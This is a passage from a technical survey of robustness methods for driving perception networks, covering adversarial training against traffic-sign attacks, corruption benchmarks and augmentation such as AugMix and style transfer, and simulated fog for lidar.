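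The best-known defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses. Instead of the average loss on the training images, adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause near each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

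Here $\delta$ is a change to the image and $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The engineer has to choose $S$. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, change by at most 8.

One training step for one image goes like this:

1. The training program adds a small random change that stays within the limit.
2. It calculates how the loss depends on each colour value, moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that is now more than 8 from the original. It does this seven times.
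3. It pairs the altered image with the original label, calculates how the loss on it depends on each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

The program then discards the altered image and makes a new one on the next pass through the data, because the network and its weaknesses have changed. Ordinary data augmentation doesn't adapt in this way. With seven rounds of searching before each weight update, training takes roughly eight times as long.

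The third step needs justification because a weight change that helps on one altered image might expose the network to another. Danskin's theorem provides it for smooth functions. If the program has found the worst change to an image, the direction that lowers the loss on that altered image also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not quite smooth, and the search finds only an approximately worst change, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

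For a very small limit $\varepsilon$, the worst loss is about the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, so adversarial training works much like a gradient penalty. The repeated search matters with larger limits, because networks trained against a single-step attack with a large limit overfitted to it and were not robust at all to attacks with several steps.

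On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues called this significant but "still far from satisfactory". They also found that the method needs large networks. Some small networks that could be trained ordinarily output the same category for every image after adversarial training. This could be a problem for carmakers, whose networks have to fit on the car's computer.

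### The cost in clean accuracy

The same CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a difference of 7.9 errors per hundred clean images. If the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, adversarial training removes 45.8 errors per hundred attacked images, so it lowers the total number of errors only if more than about 15% of all images are attacked. Altered signs are surely much rarer than that on the road. A carmaker could still want the protection because a missed stop sign is worse than most errors, but it would have to argue from the severity of the errors rather than their number.

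Later networks lose less accuracy on clean images, but they still lose some. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks, published up to 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the limit of 8, and 8.5 points on ImageNet under a limit of 4. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories than CIFAR-10, it was 17.5 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 network reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under a standard set of attacks, far better than the 2017 results.

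Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training must reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that it must in a simple setting. An example with two kinds of sign illustrates the idea. Suppose a sign's outline indicates the right answer 95% of the time, while many faint patterns together indicate it almost always. The outline then misleads in five cases per hundred. A network that is 99% accurate can be wrong in at most one of these, so it has to follow the faint patterns in at least four. If an attacker reverses the faint patterns, they contradict the outline in the 95 cases where the outline is right, and the network still follows them at least four times out of five. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%, whereas a network that used only the outline would score 95% with or without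 the attacker.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a single solution could be both accurate and robust. They then used robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels additional images for training the robust one. On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images compared with adversarial training alone. Part of the loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from having too little data, and engineers can reduce that part.

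Adversarial training may also be easier with traffic signs than with general photographs. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik trained a small network on 16 kinds of US sign. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 98.7%. Adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 4 gave 99.1%, and raising the limit gradually to 16 gave 97.0%. At a limit of 32, clean accuracy fell to 65.6%.

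### Removing non-robust features

Schwalbe and Schels's other suggestion for preparing the data was to remove non-robust features. The idea comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any number $f(x)$ that one can calculate from an image, scaled so that its average is zero. With two categories labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

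$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0.$$

It is robust if this remains true after the attacker has done the worst that $S$ permits:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A feature is non-robust if it helps predict the label but an attacker could reverse it without anyone noticing. A faint texture that happens to occur mostly on stop signs would be non-robust, while the sign's red octagon would presumably be robust. Ordinary training does not favour either feature, because it rewards whatever predicts the label.

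Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from training images indirectly, because nobody can list a network's features and delete the unwanted ones from a photograph. They first trained a network adversarially, assuming that it would use mostly robust features. For each training image, they then picked a second image at random from the training set and changed its pixels over 1,000 small steps, until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the first. They gave the result the first image's label. Anything in the second image that the robust network ignored stayed more or less as it was, but it could not help predict the label because that image had been picked without regard to the label.

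They trained a new ResNet-50 on the filtered images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal CIFAR-10 images. This time the limit applied to the total length of the change, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about 2 on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | Clean | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
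| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered with a non-robust network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The network in the third row was not trained on any adversarial examples, yet it became far more robust than the one in the first row. The last row is a control, which shows that the filtering procedure does not have this effect with just any network.

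The method is less attractive as an engineering tool because it requires an adversarially trained network, which outperforms the new one on every reported measure. A team might still use the filtered images to train other kinds of network with less computation, since Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the second network had a different design from the first. However, a car's camera produces normal images, so a network trained on filtered ones would face a distribution shift. Under the weaker attack, such a network was 62.5% accurate on new filtered images but only about 48% accurate on normal ones.

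A second experiment helps to explain the drop in clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues made changes to images that people could not see but that caused an ordinary network to assign each image to another, randomly chosen category. They then labelled each image with that category, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images with correct labels. Non-robust features therefore contain real information, which a network loses if it cannot use them.

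These experiments all used CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with nine groups of animals, not road scenes. Filtering also can't remove weaknesses that are not in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit non-robust features from what it calls adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for the possibility of such bugs.

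### Stickers and faint changes

A sticker falls outside the limits in both of these methods. White paper on a red sign can change a colour value by more than 200, when the usual limit is 8 or 16, but it leaves most of the sign unchanged. Wu and colleagues tested whether training against faint changes to the whole image still helps against stickers. They added stickers digitally to 40 photographs of stop signs. They consider this a harder test for the network than a real attack, because a printed sticker has to work when photographed from many viewpoints.

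The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing here adds noise to the training images and, at test time, takes the most frequent answer over 1,000 noisy copies of each image. The last two rows show the paper's own method, occlusion-based training. The sticker column gives the results for the strongest attack.

| Training | All signs, clean | Stop signs, clean | Stop signs, stickers |
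|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 100% | 25% |
| Adversarial, limit of 16 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Occlusion-based, quick search | 95.8% | 100% | 84% |
| Occlusion-based, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 90.5% |

Adversarial training did make the network more robust to faint attacks on these signs. Under an attack with a limit of 8, the adversarially trained network classified 86.8% of signs correctly, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary one. It had learned to withstand the changes in $S$, which do not include stickers. Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on photographs of faces, where this mismatch lowered accuracy. With an adversarial patch over 5% of the picture, accuracy was 80.7% after ordinary training and 48.3% after adversarial training.

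Raising the limit until it includes stickers doesn't work either. Training already broke down at a limit of 32. Mądry and colleagues point out that once every value may move by half the full range, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no network could classify. A limit on each pixel doesn't restrict how many pixels change, yet a driver can still recognise a stickered stop sign because the stickers change only part of it.

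Occlusion-based training keeps the min-max formula but changes $S$ to let the attacker put one small rectangle anywhere on the image, with almost any content. The program slides a plain grey rectangle over the sign to find the position that raises the loss most, searches for the worst pattern to put inside it, and trains on the result. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist ten positions. In the tests behind the table, the rectangle was 7 by 7 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, about 5% of the area.

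The test stickers were several small rectangles in fixed places, so the protection carried over to a pattern different from the one used in training. It also carried over to larger patches, but weakened as they grew. In a separate test on all kinds of sign, with a patch covering 10% of the image, the ordinary network had 58.6% accuracy and the occlusion-trained one had 88.4%. With a patch covering 25%, their accuracies were 22.5% and 58.7%, respectively.

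Clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points with the quick search and 6.2 with the full one, more than it fell with adversarial training at a limit of 16. By the same rough estimate as before, the quick version would reduce total errors if about 5% of signs had such stickers. Forty test images of one kind of sign are also a small sample for any of these percentages.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues included recent networks in their comparison. Printed patches reduced accuracy on GTSRB to between 50% and 67%, depending on the network. Their language-guided method, LAMDA, raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.1 points. Smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of the image, changed it by between −6.6 and +0.4 points when the networks were trained without noise, so the good result for smoothing in the table above may depend on training with noise. The study excluded adversarial training because it allowed only clean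 training images, and it did not test occlusion-based training, so it is unclear whether language guidance performs as well as either.

### What happens on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition system under real driving conditions. The attackers did not know the system's weights. This was good evidence that adversarial signs could be a problem on real roads, but it came from a single system.

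*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested published attacks on the sign recognition of production cars. An attack could succeed 100% of the time against a particular function, but success on one system did not reliably predict success on another. The overall success rate was much lower than one would expect from the academic papers.

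Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason may be a kind of memory common in commercial systems. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, even if the camera no longer recognises it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore succeed in every frame from the moment the sign becomes readable.

With the same network and stickers, an attack's success can depend heavily on how the system combines readings from several frames. Suppose the stickers cause a misreading in 85% of frames, about the rate in the drive-by test, and the system checks ten independent frames. If it takes a majority vote, which Eykholt and colleagues thought likely, the attack succeeds about 99% of the time. If one correct reading is enough, the attack succeeds only when all ten frames are misread, which happens about 20% of the time.

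Memory makes the opposite attack easier. A fake sign that fools the network in only 15% of frames would almost never win a majority vote, but it has an 80% chance of entering the memory at least once. Frames are also not really independent. The graffiti-like stickers stopped fooling the network only at close range, and a memory that first records the stop sign from three metres away is of no use.

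The memory probably does not fully explain the low success rate, since it protects real signs but makes fake ones easier to plant. The attacks probably also failed because they were designed for academic networks, whose weights the attackers knew. The low success rate is reassuring about these cars and these attacks. But because Wang and colleagues tested finished cars, it is not evidence that adversarial training, or any other kind of regularisation, made the networks inside more robust.

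More recent work has not closed the gap. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested a new sign attack on printed examples, but its main target was again a small GTSRB classifier, and the prints were A4, much smaller than real signs. The attack succeeded less often at greater distances. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for testing complete driving systems. It cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect once tracking, planning and control were included.

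Accuracy on stickered signs is a sensible way to compare training methods because it isolates the network from the rest of the system. It does not measure the chance that a car will miss a stop sign, and using it as an estimate could make that chance look too high or too low. A mediocre network with a good memory may register nearly every hidden sign, while a better network may read the sign correctly only when the car is too close to stop. To measure that chance, testers would have to drive towards the sign and record the distance at which the car first registers it correctly.

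## Restyled training images and simulated corruptions

Every car eventually has to cope with snow, low light or a blurred image, whereas altered signs are rare. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) measured how much such corruptions affect detectors and tested a form of data augmentation in which a program repaints each training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Adding the repainted images to the training data raised a detector's score on corrupted street scenes by 41%, with almost no loss on clean ones. Later research suggests that the size of such a gain depends heavily on which corruptions the test contains.

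### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for this kind of test with ImageNet-C. They wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
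- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, camera movement, and fast movement towards an object.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, local stretching, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption comes at five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. A network's score is its average performance across all of these versions, whereas adversarial robustness is tested by searching for the worst change to each image.

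Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions because they want to estimate how a network copes with unforeseen degradations. Engineers may train on other kinds of altered image and can use four extra corruptions to choose settings.

Michaelis and colleagues adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them to three detection data sets: PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes. The corrupted versions are PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. More recently, *DRIVE-C* applied the same approach to driving video, with 12 degradations at five severities. It uses only ten source clips of about four seconds each and has no object labels for scoring a detector.

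For detection, the main measure is mean performance under corruption. If $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's average precision under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}.$$

Relative performance under corruption is the score on corrupted images divided by the score on clean ones, a measure Klingner and colleagues used for segmentation. If a detector scores 40 on clean images and 20 on corrupted ones, its ratio is 50%. If it scores 39 and 24 after retraining, the ratio rises to about 62%, because it has lost one point on clean images and gained four on corrupted ones.

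The ratio can be misleading by itself. A detector that scored 25 on clean images and 18 on corrupted ones would have a ratio of 72%, although it would be worse than the retrained one on both. Michaelis and colleagues therefore rank detectors by mean performance under corruption and report the ratio alongside it. But the mean gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as fog, which is unlikely to match what a car's camera encounters.

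### How far standard detectors fell

Michaelis and colleagues tested widely used detectors trained only on ordinary images. The table shows a selection. Faster R-CNN, the detector in most of their experiments, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them.

| Test images | Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
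| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| COCO | Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Cityscapes | Mask R-CNN | 37.5 | 11.7 | 31.1% |

Detectors did worst on the Cityscapes street scenes, losing about two thirds of their score on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. The PASCAL figures are not directly comparable with the others, because the PASCAL score counts a box as correct if its intersection over union with the labelled box is at least 50%, while the other two scores average over this threshold and stricter ones.

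A better encoder helped more than better later stages. Replacing the encoder in Faster R-CNN with the strongest alternative raised the COCO score by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Cascade R-CNN, which improves the later stages, gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. The later stages apparently can't recover much once a corruption has damaged the features.

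The size of a pixel change was a poor guide to how much it harmed detection. Detectors performed comparatively well under fog and brightness changes, which alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, and far worse under impulse noise, which alters only a few pixels. This is another reason why the limits on the total length of an input change used in Lipschitz certificates have little relevance to everyday corruptions.

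### Why repainting might help

The idea of repainting images came from research on which image features classifiers use. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of a ResNet-50's.

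Texture is often enough to classify ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines. The correct category was among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% when they trained and tested the same design on restyled photographs. A network trained on restyled images therefore has to learn more about shape. Noise and snow tend to damage fine texture more than outlines, so this network should lose less accuracy on corrupted images.

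The repainting method, adaptive instance normalisation or AdaIN, works as follows:

1. A pretrained network turns the photograph and the painting into features.
2. For each feature, the program replaces the photograph's average and spread with the painting's.
3. A decoder turns the result back into an image.

If a feature has the value $x$ at some point in the photograph, its new value is

$$z=\sigma_s\,\frac{x-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\mu_s,$$

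where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the photograph, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are those over the painting. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are 10 and 2 in the photograph, and 4 and 6 in the painting. A value of 12 is one standard deviation above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 4 + 6 = 10, which is one standard deviation above the painting's mean. High values stay high relative to their surroundings, so the layout of the scene survives while its colours and textures change. The objects also stay in place, so the original boxes still fit and nobody has to label the new images.

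Training on images restyled as paintings raised the ResNet-50's bias towards shape from 22% to 81% and made it more robust to every distortion tested except blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail, which the network may have come to rely on.

It is less certain that the preference for shape causes the robustness. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which training on edge drawings made a network prefer shape but did not make it more robust. Repainting might work mainly because it makes the training images more varied.

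### Replacing images or adding them

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on repainted images alone, and on both together.

| Test images | Training images | Clean | Corrupted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| | Repainted | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| | Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO | Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| | Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
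| | Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes | Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| | Repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| | Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Replacing the ordinary images with repainted ones was a poor choice. It gave the highest ratio of corrupted to clean scores on all three data sets, but mainly because the clean scores dropped so much. On COCO, the detector trained only on repainted images did worse than the one trained on ordinary images, even when tested on corrupted images.

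Adding the repainted images to the training data gave the best score on corrupted images for all three datasets. The score on clean images fell by 0.1 points on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes and by 1.7 on COCO. On Cityscapes, the score on corrupted images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, which is a large improvement for a method that needs no new labels, but it was still less than half the score on clean images.

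The repainted images helped less when they were used only to pretrain the encoder. Pretraining on both kinds of image raised the score on corrupted PASCAL images from 45.7 to 50.6, while training the detector itself on both kinds raised it from 48.6 to 56.2.

Hamscher and colleagues extended the method to segmentation on Cityscapes. They divided each image into random cells and repainted the cells in different styles, so that texture could change abruptly in the middle of a road or a car. Both a convolutional network and a transformer became more robust to corruptions and attacks. Repainting only some of the cells largely preserved the score on clean images, while repainting all of them increased robustness further but lowered that score more. The corruptions they tested were contrast changes, noise, and filters that remove fine or coarse detail, but not simulated weather.

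### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Engineers could also train networks directly on corrupted images instead of using paintings. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested how well training on some corruptions prepares a network for others. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Some networks trained on one distortion, some on uniform noise plus one other distortion, and two on every distortion except one.

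A network trained on a single distortion outperformed people on that distortion. On the others, it sometimes did slightly better than an ordinary network and sometimes worse. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing under uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

Training on more distortions did not solve this. The two networks in the last group were each trained on eight distortions, with either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise left out. Both reached high accuracy on all eight, but they were right only 11% to 14% of the time on the noise they had not seen, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. Networks trained on pairs of distortions improved in some cases, but they also trained for twice as long, which may account for much of the improvement.

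Training a network on certain corruptions therefore gives a carmaker weak evidence that it will handle others. However, the experiment applied one distortion at a time and did not show whether a richer mixture would work better.

### Mixing many augmentations

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed such a mixture. AugMix alters a training image in four steps:

1. It applies between one and three randomly chosen operations in a row, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels.
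2. It does this three times, starting from the original each time.
3. It averages the three results with random weights.
4. It blends the average with the original image, again with a random weight.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Averaging the results of several short chains adds variety while keeping the image close enough to the original that its label remains correct.

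AugMix also adds a penalty. The program makes two altered versions of each image and compares the network's predictions for these, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with its prediction for the original, $p_0$. It then minimises

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the three sets of probabilities are from their average. It is zero if all three agree, even on the wrong category, so the ordinary loss is still necessary. AugMix is therefore both data augmentation and regularisation.

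Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. An ordinary network misclassified 26.9% of the images. Training on single random chains reduced this to 17.0%, and averaging several chains reduced it to 13.1%. Adding the penalty reduced it to 11.2%.

On ImageNet-C, researchers usually report mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. A score of 100 matches AlexNet, and lower is better. AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding repainted images lowered the mean corruption error further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

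To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues removed from AugMix every operation that overlapped with an ImageNet-C corruption, including brightness and contrast changes, noise and blur. AugMix still improved accuracy on all 15 corruption types. This looks like a good answer to the 2018 result, because the network had apparently learned to handle corruptions it had not been trained on.

### When the training images resemble the test

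Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argued that removing training operations identical to the test corruptions is not enough. For example, averaging an image with a copy shifted sideways produces an effect much like motion blur. Training on such images exposes a network to something close to the test, even without a blur filter.

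They measured this closeness with a network trained on ordinary images. To describe an image change $t$, they applied it to 100 images and recorded the average shift $f(t)$ in the network's last internal features. For a set of augmentations $A$ and a type of corruption $C$, they then calculated the minimal sample distance:

$$d(A,C)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Mintun and colleagues measured the distance from the average corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They used the closest augmentation rather than the average because, in a small experiment with two corruptions, a few similar training examples were enough to keep the error low. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

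The main experiment used nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour. Mintun and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 512 possible subsets of these operations and tested each network on the 15 corruptions. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the corruptions, but not for brightness and two others. For those 12, networks whose training images came closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it.

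They then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, using the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They chose severities that would make both benchmarks about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified and, in brackets, the improvement over ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
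| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 (3.1) | 55.7 (2.0) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 (8.8) | 56.6 (1.1) |
| Ordinary and repainted images | 52.4 (5.7) | 55.8 (1.9) |
| AugMix | 49.2 (8.9) | 52.4 (5.3) |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 (17.1) | 48.3 (9.4) |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square part of the image, lost nearly all its advantage. Training on repainted images kept about a third of its advantage, and AugMix kept about 60%. AutoAugment, a set of operations that a program selected for accuracy on clean images, kept a similar share, but its original gain was much smaller. DeepAugment, which alters images using another network's internal features, did best when combined with AugMix.

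Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, and found no consistent drop between the two benchmarks, so the new corruptions were not simply harder. The effect of augmentation also varied widely between corruptions, which the average does not show. AugMix reduced the error on one new kind of noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but only from 32.4% to 32.3% on a corruption called sparkles. Training on repainted images increased the sparkles error to 37.0%.

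These results support a weaker claim for AugMix, that varied augmentation helps with unfamiliar corruptions but by less than ImageNet-C scores suggest. Mintun and colleagues attribute this benefit to breadth, since a varied set of operations is more likely to include one close to a new corruption and the unrelated operations do little harm.

However, similarity is hard to judge in advance. The two kinds of noise in the 2018 experiment look alike to people, but networks evidently do not process them as similar. The distance measure is also sometimes wrong. It placed the new kind of noise far from impulse noise, although the two are conceptually similar and every augmentation helped with the new kind.

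Cityscapes-C uses the same 15 corruption types as ImageNet-C, so the 41% gain from repainted images may overstate the benefit in other conditions. Mintun and colleagues say that glare could cause a driving system with good benchmark scores to fail. They recommend treating corruptions like any other data, using one set to choose the method and a dissimilar set for the final test.

### Newer methods and older tests

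Scores on the older benchmarks have kept rising. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, restyled computer-generated training images and reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Restyling made the images less realistic by the usual measure but more useful for training. It combined well with TrivialAugment, another set of simple operations, but not with every other augmentation.

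High scores on ImageNet-C have also become harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large collections of web images already contain blur and compression artefacts, so a network trained on these images may do well because it has seen the same corruptions before. LAION-C replaces the ImageNet-C corruptions with six new distortions that were difficult even for large models.

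In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead changed the network's first layers during training. They define a pathway as the chain of calculations from the image to one internal feature. A pathway is robust to a corruption if the corruption changes its feature little. In a ResNet-18, the share of robust pathways shrank from layer to layer, so the researchers concentrated on the layers nearest the input.

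During the first five passes through the data, the program compares the features of clean images with those of copies with altered contrast and added noise. It keeps the more stable half of the pathways and replaces the rest with variants of that half, made by flipping or rearranging the weights. Training then continues as usual. The procedure adds about 0.01% to the time of each pass in which it runs, and no time when the network is in use.

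The table gives results for ResNet-50. Clean accuracy is a percentage, and the other columns show mean corruption error, for which lower is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary, with pathway selection | 74.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| AugMix, with pathway selection | 74.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |
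| Modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Modern recipe, with pathway selection | 79.5 | 61.5 | 65.0 |

The pattern resembles the one from 2021. Pathway selection improved the ImageNet-C result by 4 to 5 points in each case, but the ImageNet-C-bar result by little more than one point, and with AugMix it made that result slightly worse. One likely reason is that the noise and contrast changes the program uses to select pathways are also among the ImageNet-C corruptions. Yang and colleagues also compared possible settings by their accuracy on ImageNet-C, and a separate set of test corruptions would guard against tuning to the test in this way. VGG19, an older convolutional network, did not fit the pattern and improved more on the dissimilar corruptions than on the standard ones.

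The gains in detection were modest, at 0.5 to 2.2 points across seven detectors on COCO-C. Faster R-CNN rose from 17.5 to 18.2 but lost 0.4 points on clean images. In 2019, training on repainted images had improved the same type of detector by 2.2 points but lowered its score on clean images by 1.7. The comparison is only rough because the training differed.

Segmentation improved more. On Yang and colleagues' own corrupted version of Cityscapes, eight networks gained between 2.3 and 6.3 points. Mask2Former, a transformer-based network, gained the most, rising from 40.8 to 47.1, while its clean score fell from 79.3 to 77.3. By the ratio from 2019, it kept 61% of its clean performance instead of 51%. On photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night, the gains were mostly much smaller, and some networks got worse.

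## Simulated fog and snow against real bad weather

A network can become more accurate on photographs with computer-generated fog without becoming more accurate in real fog. The best evidence that simulated weather helps in real weather comes from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can calculate fairly well how fog would have changed a recorded lidar scan, and detectors trained on scans altered this way made somewhat fewer errors in real fog and snow. Most of the accuracy loss from bad weather remained, however, and the results for cameras are weaker.

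### How fog changes a lidar scan

A lidar sends out short pulses of near-infrared light and times the echoes. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is about 30 metres away, since the light covers the distance twice. Each point in the resulting scan has a position and an intensity, which is the strength of the echo. A detector then draws three-dimensional boxes around the cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

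Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and back, so solid objects return fainter echoes. The droplets also reflect some light back, which creates a false echo closer to the car. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo of each pulse may therefore miss the object and record a point in the air in front of it.

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, wrote a program that adds these effects to clear-weather scans. If an object at distance $R_0$ returns an echo of intensity $i$ in clear weather, its intensity in fog is

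$$i_{\text{hard}}=i\,e^{-2\alpha R_0},$$

where $\alpha$ describes the density of the fog. With visibility of about 50 metres, $\alpha$ is 0.06, and an object 30 metres away returns less than 3% of its clear-weather intensity. With visibility of 150 metres, it returns about 30%.

The program treats each point in the scan as follows:

1. It calculates the weakened echo from the object.
2. It calculates the echo from the fog in front of the object, in steps of 10 centimetres, and finds the peak.
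3. If the fog's echo is stronger, it moves the point along the beam to that peak, with some random variation so that the false points don't form a perfect ring around the car. Otherwise it leaves the point where it is and lowers its intensity.

In both the simulation and real recordings, false points appear mostly where the beam meets nothing solid nearby, such as the open space beyond a guardrail. They are rare in front of a hillside, which returns a strong echo.

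As with repainted photographs, the original boxes still fit. But a distant car in thick fog can lose nearly all its points and still keep its box, so the label marks a car that is barely visible in the scan.

### Tests in real fog

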